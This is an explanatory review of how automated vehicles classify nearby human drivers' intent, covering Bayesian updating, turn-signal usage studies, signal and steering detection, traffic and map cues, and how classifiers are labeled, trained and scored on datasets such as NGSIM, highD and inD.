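# Classifying a Human Driver's Intent: Turn Signals, Steering and Traffic Cues, and the Risk of Errors for Automated Vehicles

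## What it means to classify a driver's intent

Classifying a driver's intent means using sensor measurements to predict which maneuver a human driver is about to make. An automated vehicle needs these predictions for nearby drivers because it has to choose its own speed and path before they finish their maneuvers. Engineers usually design the classifier to choose from a short list: stay in lane, change lanes, turn, or go straight.

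On a three-lane highway, an automated vehicle is in the left lane when a car slightly ahead of it in the middle lane starts to drift toward the line between them. The car's turn signal is off, but this is weak evidence that it will stay in its lane, since drivers often change lanes without signaling. The driver may be about to pull out around a slow truck, or may be glancing at a phone and will correct in a second. If the automated vehicle brakes and the car stays in its lane, the automated vehicle has slowed unnecessarily with traffic behind it, but if it keeps its speed and the car moves over, it no longer has enough room to brake gently.

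### Intent as a hidden variable

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), a survey of 200 driver models, distinguishes a driver's physical state from their internal state. The physical state covers position, orientation and velocity, which sensors can measure with varying accuracy. The internal state covers the driver's goals, habits and picture of the surroundings. Intent belongs to the internal state, which no external sensor can measure, so software has to infer it. Most of the models in the survey do so by assigning a probability to each of a few possible behaviors. That makes intent a hidden discrete variable, meaning that it takes one of a few values and nobody observes it directly.

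For highways, the usual classes of intent are lane keeping, left lane change and right lane change. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) defines them precisely enough to compute. At any moment, the intent is "left" if a left lane change occurs within the next *h* seconds, "right" if a right lane change does, and "keep" if neither does. The paper tests values of *h*, the prediction horizon, from one to six seconds. A car that will change to the left lane in four seconds therefore counts as "keep" under a three-second horizon and as "left" under a five-second one, even though nothing about the driver is different.

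This definition does not depend on the driver's mental state. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, reserve the word "intention" for a conscious and deliberate action. By their definition, the driver with the phone does not intend to change lanes, even if the car ends up in the next one. The definition of Kılınç and colleagues counts that driver as a lane changer, and counts someone who badly wants to change lanes but finds no gap for six seconds as a lane keeper. It is more useful for an automated vehicle, because a car that crosses the line occupies the same space whether or not its driver meant to cross. Intent in this sense is the maneuver the driver is about to make. A few of the models that Brown and colleagues review, however, keep separate classes for intentional and unintentional maneuvers.

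At intersections, the basic classes are straight, left and right. Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier (2014), in *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles*, compare methods that use this set with others that add stopping, and with one that only predicts whether a driver will obey a traffic light or run it. Other classes are more specific. Brown and colleagues describe models that predict which gap a merging car will take, or whether a driver on the main road will yield to it, and Fang and colleagues describe a dataset with 22 kinds of intention for vehicles, pedestrians and riders. More classes give the automated vehicle more information, but neighboring classes become harder to tell apart. Brown and colleagues note that both the number of classes and their distinctness affect performance. A short list, however, can omit what the driver intends to do. If the only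 classes are straight, left and right, the classifier will spread its probability over three wrong answers when a driver is about to make a U-turn.

All these classes belong to what Doshi and Trivedi (2011), in *Tactical driver behavior prediction and intent inference*, call the tactical level of driving. They distinguish it from the strategic level, where a driver picks a route, and the operational level, which consists of single movements of the wheel and pedals.

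### The car's own driver and everyone else

Researchers use "driver intent" for two different problems. In the first, a driver-assistance system, such as one that warns of a car in the blind spot, monitors the driver of the car it is installed in. It receives the steering angle, pedal positions and indicator switch setting as electrical signals, and a camera can watch the driver's face. Xing, Lv and Wang (2019), in *Driver lane change intention inference for intelligent vehicles*, survey only this kind of work. Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2015), in *Car that Knows Before You Do*, combined a face camera with a road camera, a speed logger, GPS and street maps, and recorded ten drivers over 1,180 miles. The face camera is useful because drivers tend to check the traffic beside them before changing lanes and to scan the cross traffic at intersections.

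An automated vehicle observing the car in the next lane has almost none of this information. In the fullest version of their method, Kılınç and colleagues use 28 features. Four describe the target vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road. The other 24 describe the eight positions around it: whether there is a car in each, how far away it is and how fast it is closing or falling back. Nothing comes from inside the cabin, and a system that used the turn signal would have to detect the lamp with a camera instead of reading the switch. Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2016), in *Looking at Humans in the Age of Self-Driving and Highly Automated Vehicles*, found no studies at that time that directly observed the people in surrounding vehicles, although human drivers do this every day.

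Surveys often put the two problems side by side. In the table where Lefèvre and colleagues compare methods, some rows rely on steering angle or head tracking and others on position and speed alone. Jain and colleagues could anticipate maneuvers 3.5 seconds ahead, but they relied partly on a view of the driver's face, so it would be a mistake to expect the same from an automated vehicle observing a driver in another car.

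The size of this handicap is debatable. *Mind2Drive* (2026) tries to get still closer to the car's own driver by using EEG (electrical activity of the brain, recorded at the scalp) during real driving. It argues that motion-based methods are tied to the moment when movement begins and so miss the earlier stages of an intention. That is a fair criticism of relying on the target vehicle's own motion, but the surrounding traffic can reveal an intention sooner. For example, a car closing on a slow truck with an empty lane beside it is a good candidate for a lane change before it has moved sideways. However, Kılınç and colleagues found that the target vehicle's own motion had the largest influence on their predictions, which is roughly what the EEG researchers would expect.

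### From perception to planning

In an automated vehicle, intent classification comes between perception and planning. Perception uses the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners to describe which vehicles are nearby, where they are and how fast they are moving. Prediction extends that description a few seconds ahead, and the planner then picks a path and speed that suit the predicted future. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) states that perception describes the current scene but planning requires an understanding of how that scene may change.

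A system could predict a car's path by extrapolating its current motion, without classifying the driver's intent. Suppose the drifting car is 1.8 meters wide, starts in the center of a lane 3.6 meters wide, and moves sideways at 0.3 meters per second. Its side starts 0.9 meters from the line, so at constant velocity it reaches the line in three seconds. The calculation gives the same answer for a driver who is changing lanes and for one who will correct after one second. It also gives the wrong answer for a third driver, who is centered now but will swing out in two seconds. Lefèvre and colleagues therefore put the useful range of purely physical prediction at less than a second.

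Adding uncertainty to the extrapolated path helps only to a limited extent, because the common approach surrounds the path with a single bell curve that widens over time. Lefèvre and colleagues point out that one such curve cannot represent several distinct maneuvers. If half the drivers in this situation change lanes and half return to their lane, the average path runs along the lane line, where hardly anyone will drive. Software that classifies intent can predict one path for a lane change and another for lane keeping, and assign a probability to each.

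The label is useful alongside the path for other reasons too. Asamoah and colleagues observe that a predicted trajectory shows where a vehicle may go but not which maneuver it is making, and a lane change affects more than one car because it closes a gap in one lane and opens a gap in another. Lefèvre and colleagues describe how software can also use the label to judge risk, by comparing the maneuver a driver seems to intend with the one that traffic rules require and raising an alarm if the two conflict. This avoids computing every possible trajectory of every vehicle, which can take too long for real-time use. The label doesn't specify the maneuver's timing or shape. "Left lane change" covers both a slow merge and a sudden swerve, so the planner needs a path as well.

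The chain can also run in both directions. Schulz, of BMW and the Technical University of Munich, argues that prediction and planning are no longer separate problems when two vehicles interact closely, because the automated vehicle's own decision may change the other driver's. In the highway scene, if the automated vehicle slows down, it opens the gap and may prompt the lane change it was trying to predict.

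### Bayes' rule

Most of the probabilistic methods in this field rest on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in:

P(intent | observations) = P(observations | intent) × P(intent) / P(observations)

P(intent) is the prior, the probability of each intent before the new observation. P(observations | intent) is the likelihood, or how probable the observation would be if the driver had that intent. The result, on the left, is the posterior. The term at the far right only scales the posteriors so they add up to one.

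Suppose, using made-up numbers, that out of 10,000 cars in the middle lane, 400 will change left in the next four seconds, 200 will change right and 9,400 will stay. A drift like the one in the scene shows up in 60% of the cars about to go left, 6% of those that stay and 1% of those about to go right. Then 240 drifting cars are about to change left, 564 will stay and two are about to change right. The posterior for a left change is 240 out of 806, or about 30%. Although the drift is ten times as common among cars about to go left as among those that stay, a drifting car is still more likely than not to stay, because lane changes are rare at any given moment.

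This result depends heavily on the prior. If the calculation had started from equal probabilities for the three classes, the same drift would have given about 90%. Jain and colleagues assume equal priors over maneuvers. Kılınç and colleagues also start from equal probabilities, but at each frame they apply the rates at which intents persist or change in the recorded data, so the initial probabilities matter less over time.

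Each posterior can serve as the prior for the next observation. If the drift continues and a second observation carries as much evidence as the first, the probability rises from 30% to about 81%. That condition is hard to meet. In data recorded at 25 frames per second, each frame is almost a copy of the last, and counting it as new evidence makes the result overconfident. Kılınç and colleagues assume in their method that each observation depends only on the current intent, but they concede that this most likely holds only approximately.

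Keeping the posterior separate from the decision is also useful. If the estimated probability of a lane change is 30%, a classifier that reports only the most probable class would output "keep". A planner that receives the 30% estimate might reasonably ease off the accelerator, provided that about three in ten such cars do move over.

### Recognition and anticipation

A system can recognize a maneuver once it has begun or anticipate it beforehand. Anticipation is harder but more valuable, because a car traveling at 110 kilometers per hour covers about 30 meters in each second of warning.

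The boundary between anticipating a lane change and recognizing one depends on when the lane change is taken to begin. For Kılınç and colleagues, anticipation comes before the driver physically begins the lane change. Jain and colleagues speak of anticipating a lane change before the wheels touch the lane markings. In the example above, the car drifts for three seconds before it reaches the line. A system that reacts one second into the drift has anticipated the lane change by Jain and colleagues' standard, with two seconds to spare, but has only recognized it by Kılınç and colleagues' standard. A claim to predict maneuvers some seconds ahead therefore means little unless the reader knows which moment those seconds are counted back from.

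*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that a longer prediction horizon allows earlier warning, but the cues are less explicit that early and uncertainty grows. The timing of cues also varies. Jain and colleagues found that the interval between a driver's head movement and the maneuver depends on speed, traffic and location, and they criticize earlier classifiers for assuming that informative cues always appear at a fixed time before the maneuver.

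### From 1999 to the present

The early work was about the car's own driver. Pentland and Liu (1999), in *Modeling and Prediction of Human Behavior*, proposed describing human behavior as a series of simple motion patterns, with probabilities for passing from one to the next, and reported 95% accuracy at predicting drivers' next actions from their initial preparatory movements. Oliver and Pentland (2000), in *Graphical models for driver behavior recognition in a SmartCar*, applied the idea on real roads. More than 70 people drove their instrumented car around Boston for 75 minutes. Their models covered seven maneuvers, including passing, turning and changing lanes, and on average predicted a maneuver one second before it started. *A Driver Behavior Recognition Method Based on a Driver Model Framework* (2000) reports a driving-simulator study that used steering behavior to distinguish emergency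 lane changes, normal lane changes and lane keeping, with the aim of a smooth handover between the driver and the assistance system.

During the following decade, researchers turned to general-purpose classifiers with hand-picked features. According to Asamoah and colleagues, larger collections of naturalistic driving data then moved the field toward neural networks that learn their own features from sequences of motion. Two of the most used datasets, NGSIM and highD, record highway traffic from above. They don't show drivers' faces, but they made it much easier to study drivers from the outside because every recorded car is a possible target vehicle. Interest also shifted from classifying the maneuver to predicting the path, and by 2022 Fang and colleagues found that trajectory prediction had drawn more attention than the other prediction tasks.

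The three highway classes have remained in use through several generations of methods. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) applies three kinds of neural network to them, and *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) uses them with data from two groups of drivers. In 2026, Kılınç and colleagues returned to step-by-step Bayesian updating, partly to get probabilities reliable enough for a planner to use, and Asamoah and colleagues predicted a class and a path together for every relevant vehicle in the scene.

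Asamoah and colleagues reached accuracies of 90.12% and 90.97% on two NGSIM highways, using the recorded motion of cars in freeway traffic. Twenty-seven years earlier, Pentland and Liu reported 95%, but they worked from drivers' own preparatory movements. The lower accuracies therefore don't show that the field has gone backwards, since recorded traffic is much closer to what an automated vehicle has to go on.

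## The cues: turn signals, steering and surrounding traffic

A turn signal is the one cue that drivers give on purpose. Other cues, such as a drift toward the lane line or a slow truck ahead, arise in the course of driving, and their meaning depends on the situation. A driver can also switch the signal on well before turning or changing lanes, but many drivers don't, which is the signal's main weakness as a cue.

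### How often drivers signal

Ponziani (2012), in *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results*, reported on 12,000 vehicles that turned or changed lanes when the observer thought the driver should have signaled. Two people drove around Dayton, Ohio, one counting the signals that were on and the other counting the missing ones, according to *2012 Field Study Measures Turn Signal Use*, an article on TheNewspaper.com. Drivers signaled for 75% of turns but only 51% of lane changes. A strength of the design is that the drivers didn't know anyone was counting, but Ponziani sells automatic turn-signal technology and so has an interest in finding low signaling rates.

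*Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015) found a similar result for turns. In recordings of 108 people driving on surface streets, drivers did not signal for 25% of left turns and 29% of right turns. The odds of signaling were about five times higher on major and minor roads than on local streets, and 1.5 times higher with a vehicle in front. The study concludes that the signal alone may be too unreliable to predict a driver's path.

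Rates for lane changes vary more, partly because researchers sampled different kinds of lane change. For *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004) lent two instrumented vehicles to 16 commuters in Virginia and recorded 8,667 lane changes with no experimenter in the car. They examined 500 of these in detail and found that drivers signaled only 44% of the time. That figure is a poor estimate for ordinary driving because urgent lane changes and ones that cut off another vehicle were overrepresented among the 500. The variation between drivers, whose individual rates ranged from 0 to 92%, is probably more useful.

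A late signal is also of little use for anticipating a maneuver. In *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures*, Lin and Bao extracted 31,211 overtaking lane changes made at more than 55 miles per hour from the everyday driving of 130 instrumented cars. Drivers signaled in about 70% of them, but half of those signals came after the car had begun to move over. When drivers signaled first, they did so an average of 1.7 seconds before moving left and 2.2 seconds before moving right.

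In *Exploring Turn Signal Usage Patterns in Lane Changes*, Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2023) studied 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden. Drivers signalled before starting the lane change in 60% of cases, after starting it in 33%, and not at all in 7%. Eleven professional test drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes, so the sample isn't typical.

The two studies also defined the start of a lane change differently. Lin and Bao used the first sideways movement toward the new lane, whereas Jokhio and colleagues generally waited until the car was moving sideways at 0.15 meters per second. The later starting point gives drivers more time to signal before the lane change counts as begun, which may explain part of the difference between the 60% in Sweden and the roughly 36% of lane changes in Lin and Bao's data that began with the signal already on.

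Most of these figures come from instruments inside the signaling car. A Shanghai study summarized by Jokhio and colleagues is closer to what an automated vehicle would see, because researchers used forward-facing video to note whether neighboring drivers signaled as they cut in. Fewer than half did, on every type of road. The Swedish drivers, however, were less likely to omit the signal when a vehicle was behind them in the lane they were entering. An automated vehicle in that position, where it most needs the warning, may therefore get one more often than the averages suggest.

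### How much one signal changes the prediction

Lee and colleagues found that the commuters they studied changed lanes about once every 2.8 miles. At 110 kilometers per hour, that is once every two and a half minutes, or a little over a 3% chance of a lane change in any five-second window. The example here uses 5%, a round figure for somewhat busier traffic. It also assumes that drivers signal in 60% of lane changes, as in Sweden, and that 1% of cars staying in their lane show a signal because the driver forgot to cancel it or changed their mind. The 1% is a guess, since none of these studies measured it.

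Out of 10,000 cars, 500 will then change lanes, 300 of them with a signal. Another 9,500 will stay, 95 of them with a signal. Bayes' rule gives:

P(change | signal) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.76

P(change | no signal) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02

A turn signal raises the chance of a lane change from 5% to about 76%, but the absence of a signal lowers it only to about 2%. Because so many cars are not signaling, that 2% still amounts to 200 of the 500 lane changes.

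The result for a lit signal depends more on the guessed 1% than on the measured 60%. If drivers signaled in only 30% of lane changes, a signal would still mean a 61% chance of a lane change. If the 60% held but 3% of lane keepers showed a signal instead of 1%, the chance would fall to 51%. Drivers who signal before a lane change tend to do so about two seconds ahead, so five seconds ahead most signals are still off, and an unlit signal is even weaker evidence that the driver will stay in the lane. The calculation is a single update, and Bayesian filters repeat it as new observations arrive.

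### Recognizing a flashing lamp

So far the calculation assumes that the automated vehicle knows whether the signal is on. In practice its software has to work this out from camera images, and one image isn't enough because a flashing lamp is dark about half the time. *TLD* (Chai, Mu and Xu, 2024) describes one method. A neural network finds the vehicles in each frame, and a tracker links the detections of the same vehicle over time. The software then crops out each vehicle and passes the crop to two more networks. One classifies the brake lights, and the other labels the turn signal as off, left, right or both.

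The last step combines these labels over time. Most turn signals flash once or twice a second. At 20 frames per second, the software treats the signal as on once the label "left" has lasted more than 0.1 seconds, or two frames, and as off only after more than 0.6 seconds of "off". A lamp that flashes once a second goes dark for half a second at a time, so the longer threshold keeps the software from mistaking the gap between flashes for a canceled signal. It also means the software detects a canceled signal more than half a second late.

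Chai and colleagues used 152,690 labeled frames, most of them from driving videos on YouTube. Their best turn-signal network labeled 98.6% of test images correctly. Overall accuracy is a weak measure here because about 95% of the images showed no signal, and another network they tested scored 95.1% by labeling every image "off". The best network found about 82% of left and right signals and 68% of hazard lights. These scores are for single images, and combining frames should remove some brief errors. But the researchers split the images at random, so shots of the same car half a second apart could end up in both the training and test sets, which tends to inflate scores.

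In *DeepSignals*, Frossard, Kee and Urtasun (2019) trained a network to recognize the flashing pattern from examples instead of setting thresholds by hand. On video from Uber's self-driving cars, it classified 74% of left signals correctly and labeled 22% as off. It recognized only 36% of hazard lights and mistook another 26% for a left or right signal. When no signal was on, it still reported one about 5% of the time.

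False reports at that rate greatly reduce the probability calculated above. Suppose for simplicity that every lane change is to the left. With the 2019 network's error rates, the software would report a left signal for about 46% of the cars that change lanes and 3.7% of those that stay, and the chance that a car reported as signaling changes lanes would drop from 76% to about 39%. The network of Chai and colleagues falsely reported a signal in only about 0.4% of images without one, which would bring the chance back up to roughly 70%. The two test sets differ, so this isn't a clean measure of progress, but it does show that the rate of false reports matters most.

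Many errors have physical causes. Chai and colleagues note that sunlight reflecting off a red lamp cover can make the lamp look lit, and that streetlights and oncoming headlights interfere at night. If another car hides the right side of the target vehicle, a left signal looks the same as hazard lights, and for such cases Frossard and colleagues include "unknown" as a possible answer. Their network also has to recognize which way the vehicle is facing, because the left signal of an oncoming car appears on the right of the image. A distant lamp may cover only a few pixels. Kong, Wenjuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Taillight Detection for Driving Intention Recognition in Multiscene Autonomous Driving* that their method stays accurate up to 30 meters away and at relative speeds up to 25 kilometers per hour. That is enough for a car in the next lane, but a vehicle at highway speed travels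 30 meters in about a second.

The software can also detect a signal correctly and still misjudge the driver's intent. A forgotten signal flashes like a deliberate one, and watching it for longer confirms only that it is on. Chai and colleagues describe truck drivers who signal left to warn the car behind that it is unsafe to overtake, and right to indicate that the way is clear. A classifier that took these signals literally would predict a lane change both times. Hazard lights may mean that a bus is stopping for passengers, so it might be right to predict no lane change.

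*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) notes that when simulators used to develop automated vehicles reconstruct traffic from recorded drives, the reconstructed vehicles can't signal because their lamps have a fixed color. The paper's simulator adds turn signals that start flashing before a car visibly moves sideways. This is an improvement, but if simulated drivers always signal in advance, a planner trained on them could come to rely on signals far more than real drivers' behavior justifies.

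### Steering seen from outside

Drivers have to turn the steering wheel before the car moves sideways, but an automated vehicle can only infer another car's wheel angle from its motion. The usual tool is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The version in *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) assumes that the tires don't slip and gives:

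yaw rate = (v / L) × tan(δ)

The yaw rate is the speed at which the car's heading rotates, v is its forward speed, L is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. Solving for the steering angle gives:

δ = arctan(L × yaw rate / v)

This works well enough at an intersection. A car with L = 2.8 meters that takes a bend with a 10-meter radius at 5 meters per second rotates at about 29 degrees per second, which implies a steering angle of about 16 degrees. On a highway the angles are tiny. At 30 meters per second, a car needs to point only 0.6 degrees away from the lane direction to drift sideways at 0.3 meters per second. If the driver takes a second to reach that heading, the front wheels turn by about a twentieth of a degree, which is too little to detect if the measured yaw rate has even a small error. *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction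 algorithm for an autonomous vehicle* (2025) adds that the simple model is reasonable only at low speeds and over short intervals, because slip matters at higher speeds.

Highway classifiers therefore mostly use the effects of steering. For example, *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) uses the heading angle, the lateral velocity and the distance from the center of the lane. With θ for the car's heading, θ_lane for the direction of the lane and d for the lateral offset from its center, the relations are:

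relative heading = θ − θ_lane

lateral velocity = v × sin(θ − θ_lane)

change in d over a short time = lateral velocity × time

The direction of the lane has to come from a map or detected lane markings, because without it a car following a curve looks like it is maneuvering. A car that follows a bend of 1,000 meters' radius at 30 meters per second has a yaw rate of 0.03 radians per second, three times that of the drifting car on a straight road. Subtracting v/R, the car's speed divided by the radius of the bend, leaves the part of the yaw rate caused by the driver moving across the lane.

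Measurement noise sets another limit. Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux (2022), in *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers*, compute lateral velocity from two positions a tenth of a second apart:

lateral velocity = [y(t + 0.05 s) − y(t − 0.05 s)] / 0.1 s

If the errors in the two positions differ by three centimeters, the result is off by 0.3 meters per second, as much as the drift in the example. Averaging over a longer period reduces the error but leaves less warning time.

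Even perfect measurements of lateral velocity would leave some ambiguity, because drivers wander within their lane. Jokhio and colleagues found that when no other vehicle was influencing the driver, the car stayed within about 0.4 meters of the lane center and moved sideways at no more than 0.17 meters per second; each held 90% of the time. Their threshold for the start of a lane change, 0.15 meters per second, lies inside this normal range. It suited their purpose because they had already picked out the lane changes, but as an alarm it would go off more than a tenth of the time in undisturbed driving. When they tried thresholds of 0.20 to 0.30 meters per second, some cars had already crossed the line by the time they reached the threshold. Because no single threshold is both early and reliable, classifiers combine lateral velocity with other features.

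The vehicle's lateral motion is usually the strongest feature. *Integrating fuzzy trajectory data and artificial intelligence methods* (2022) ranked the target vehicle's lateral speed first among its inputs. Gu (2022), in *How to choose features to improve prediction performance in lane-changing intention*, pooled earlier studies and found that inputs describing the vehicle gave better predictions than inputs describing its environment or combinations that included inputs describing the driver.

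### Head and eye movements

A camera inside the car can detect a driver's preparations before the wheel moves. *PFL-LSTR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 65% to 92% of drivers check their mirrors in the seconds before a lane change. Lee and colleagues measured glances at each mirror for their 500 lane changes. In the last three seconds before a move to the left, the probability of a glance was 0.52 for each of the rear-view and left mirrors. Before a move to the right, it was 0.55 for the rear-view mirror and 0.21 for the right mirror. A system that waited for a glance at the side mirror would miss about half of the left lane changes in this sample and about four fifths of the right ones.

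Mirror checks also produce false alarms, because drivers often look and then stay in their lane. Some are only keeping track of traffic, while others want to change lanes but give up when they notice a car coming up in the next lane. Du and colleagues added a rear-facing camera to the usual cabin and forward cameras, partly to separate these cases. They report that the information from outside the cabin reduced false alarms.

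Head movement seems to be a better cue than eye movement. *A review on machine learning-based models for lane-changing behavior prediction and recognition* (2023) describes a comparison by Doshi and Trivedi that favored head movement, and a later experiment in which eye tracking alone gave poor accuracy. There, adding eye tracking to vehicle and traffic data slightly improved three types of classifier, but a fourth did better without it. The review also covers a network that combined head movement with vehicle data and performed best two seconds before a lane change, less well at four seconds and worst at eight.

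In *CaTFormer*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far on Brain4Cars, a dataset for predicting the intent of a car's own driver.

### Slow leaders and open gaps

In Lee and colleagues' data, a slow vehicle ahead was the most common reason for changing lanes. It accounted for 37% of lane changes, and 92% of those began with a move to the left.

Khelfa and colleagues measured the same pattern on two-lane German highways, two seconds before cars crossed the center line. Drivers about to overtake were on average 59 meters behind the vehicle ahead and 6.4 meters per second faster. At constant speed, a car in that position would catch up in about nine seconds. Drivers staying in the right lane were on average 90 meters behind and only 0.3 meters per second faster, so they had little reason to move. Returning to the right lane was harder to explain because it depended on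 nearly all the distances and speed differences the researchers tested, whereas three were enough to characterize overtaking.

A driver with a reason to change lanes also needs room. Lee and colleagues estimate that 95% of drivers are comfortable starting a lane change with about 12 meters of space ahead and behind, and with a closing speed below about 6 meters per second. A large gap may therefore not be enough. Suppose a car is stuck behind a truck at 22 meters per second, and the next car in the left lane is 40 meters back but traveling at 30 meters per second. The gap is well over 12 meters, but it is shrinking by 8 meters per second and will be gone in five seconds, so most drivers would probably wait.

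Researchers turn these conditions into features in slightly different ways. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) uses an index that is positive when the neighboring lane offers larger gaps than the current one. It also divides distances by the target vehicle's speed to express them in seconds, whereas *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* divides by the speed of whichever car is behind. In the example, the first method gives a gap of 1.8 seconds and the second gives 1.3. The second is more relevant to safety, since the car behind is the one that may have to brake.

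Traffic cues are useful mainly because they change the starting probability of a lane change. If a slow truck and an open gap raise it from 5% to, say, 20%, the earlier signaling rates give a probability of 94% for a car with its signal on and 9% for a car without. Even the 9% is nearly twice the original 5%.

Surrounding traffic is weaker evidence of when a driver will change lanes, because a driver may follow a truck for minutes before pulling out, or may stay behind it. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* (2020) describes one earlier system that used positions and speeds along the road, including those of surrounding vehicles. The system predicted lane changes 4.5 seconds ahead, but with only 78% accuracy.

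An automated vehicle may also be unable to see the traffic that matters. A drone overhead records the truck in front of the target vehicle, but the target vehicle may hide that truck from an automated vehicle on the road. Kılınç and colleagues warn that treating a missing measurement as a real one can create artificial cues and overconfident estimates. If the software records "no vehicle ahead" when its view is blocked, it removes the main reason to expect a lane change. Kılınç and colleagues also found that vehicles directly alongside the target added little to the prediction, and left them out of most of their models.

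### Lanes, maps and traffic lights

Some maneuvers depend more on the road than on other traffic. Even with no slow vehicle ahead, a driver whose lane is about to end has to merge, and a driver approaching an exit may move to the right. *Two-Stream Networks for Lane-Change Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles* (2020) lists map features that earlier systems used to predict such maneuvers, including the distance to the end of the lane or the next junction, the type of lane marking, the curvature of the road and the speed limit. These features are available long before the driver acts, but a system can't tell from them which cars near an exit will take it.

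At intersections, the turns permitted from a lane limit what a driver is likely to do, and the traffic light can narrow the options further. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) gives two examples. In the first, a car is in a lane for left turns and U-turns while the light for left turns is red. It moves slowly near the U-turn opening instead of driving up to the stop line, which makes a U-turn likely. In the second, a car in a lane for going straight or turning right doesn't slow to a stop when the light for going straight turns yellow, and the model correctly predicts a right turn.

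The light can also correct a misleading impression from the car's motion. A slow car at an intersection may look as if it is stopping when it is about to set off, and according to the paper, a model that isn't given the state of the light can easily make this mistake. These are selected examples, however, and the second has an obvious alternative explanation, since a driver who doesn't slow for a yellow light may be planning to drive straight through it.

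Lane rules can also mislead a classifier. Most drivers follow them, so the classifier can become very confident that a car in a turn lane will turn. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco collided with a car that went straight from a turn lane.

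## How the classifiers are trained and scored

A classifier learns from recorded driving how much weight to give each cue. For any moment in a recording, researchers can check what the driver did a few seconds later and use that as the correct answer. They score the classifier against answers found the same way, using recordings they left out of its training.

### Turning recordings into examples

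Most labels define intent by what the vehicle does within a set time, called the prediction horizon. *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues, 2019) uses a five-second horizon and treats the moment the vehicle's center crosses the line as the time of the lane change. If the vehicle crosses lines on both sides within those five seconds, the first crossing determines the label.

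Under this crossing rule, predicting a lane change 5.1 seconds ahead counts as a false alarm, which Wirthmüller and colleagues acknowledge may lower their scores. *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes such cases as challenging because they are easy to mistake for lane changes. It adds that highD, the highway dataset it uses, has too few of them because the recorded stretch of road is short. Scores on highD are therefore probably a little too high.

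The classifier's input is often a short window of motion instead of a single frame. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* used windows of one to three seconds. For each lane change, the window ended at a random moment within the prediction horizon, so that the networks would learn to recognize lane changes at any point before the crossing. A longer horizon adds harder examples, so scores for different horizons aren't comparable. With two-second windows, one network's accuracy fell from 96.7% at a three-second horizon to 83.9% at six seconds.

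These labels depend only on what the car did later. *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy, 2015) instead had drivers label their own intent. Five people drove a motion simulator on a two-lane road and made about 200 lane changes each. They pressed a button on the steering wheel when they started preparing to change lanes, and a paddle when they began the change. Preparation lasted about three seconds on average. It began between 2.7 and 4.6 seconds before the car left its lane, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses.

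By this method, a driver waiting for a gap counts as preparing to change lanes from the moment they press the button, however long they wait. The drivers' own labels are closer to what most people mean by intent, but they are noisy. Accuracy varied widely between drivers, which the researchers attribute partly to inaccurate labeling. A model trained on all five drivers performed extremely poorly. Having to announce a plan may also change how people drive, and nobody can collect such labels from strangers on a highway.

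Labels from observers can also be inconsistent or wrong. For *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction*, three people labeled the same recordings from BMW's fleet. They agreed on almost all the lane changes but not on when each one began. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), people who watched traffic videos tended to mark small movements within a lane as lane changes, and made an average of 1.85 errors each.

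The choice of label matters most when a driver abandons a lane change. Suppose a driver moves toward the line, notices a car in the blind spot and pulls back. Under the crossing rule, every frame is labeled "keep", so a classifier that predicted a lane change is scored as wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Methods for Lane Change Intention Recognition* (Yuan, 2023) suggests that some apparent false alarms may be correct detections of failed lane changes. Labeling such an attempt as lane keeping is defensible because the car never entered the other lane, but that outcome may have depended on what the car in the blind spot did.

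### What the datasets contain

Public datasets available to researchers include highD, NGSIM and inD. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes highD's drone recordings of highway traffic and the older NGSIM recordings. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings of intersections made with the same drone method. The vehicle count for NGSIM comes from *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios* (2021).

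| Dataset | Roads | Recording | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway part) | Two highways in California, 2005–2006 | Cameras on tall buildings, 10 frames per second | 90 minutes, over 9,000 vehicles |
| highD | Six highway sites near Cologne, 2017–2018 | Drone, 25 frames per second | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles |
| inD | Four intersections in Aachen, 2017–2019 | Drone, 25 frames per second | 10 hours, over 11,500 road users |

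NGSIM mostly shows dense traffic, and its measurements are the least reliable of the three datasets. Krajewski and colleagues note that the raw data include collisions that never happened and physically implausible speeds and accelerations. Such errors also distort lateral velocity, which intent classifiers rely on heavily.

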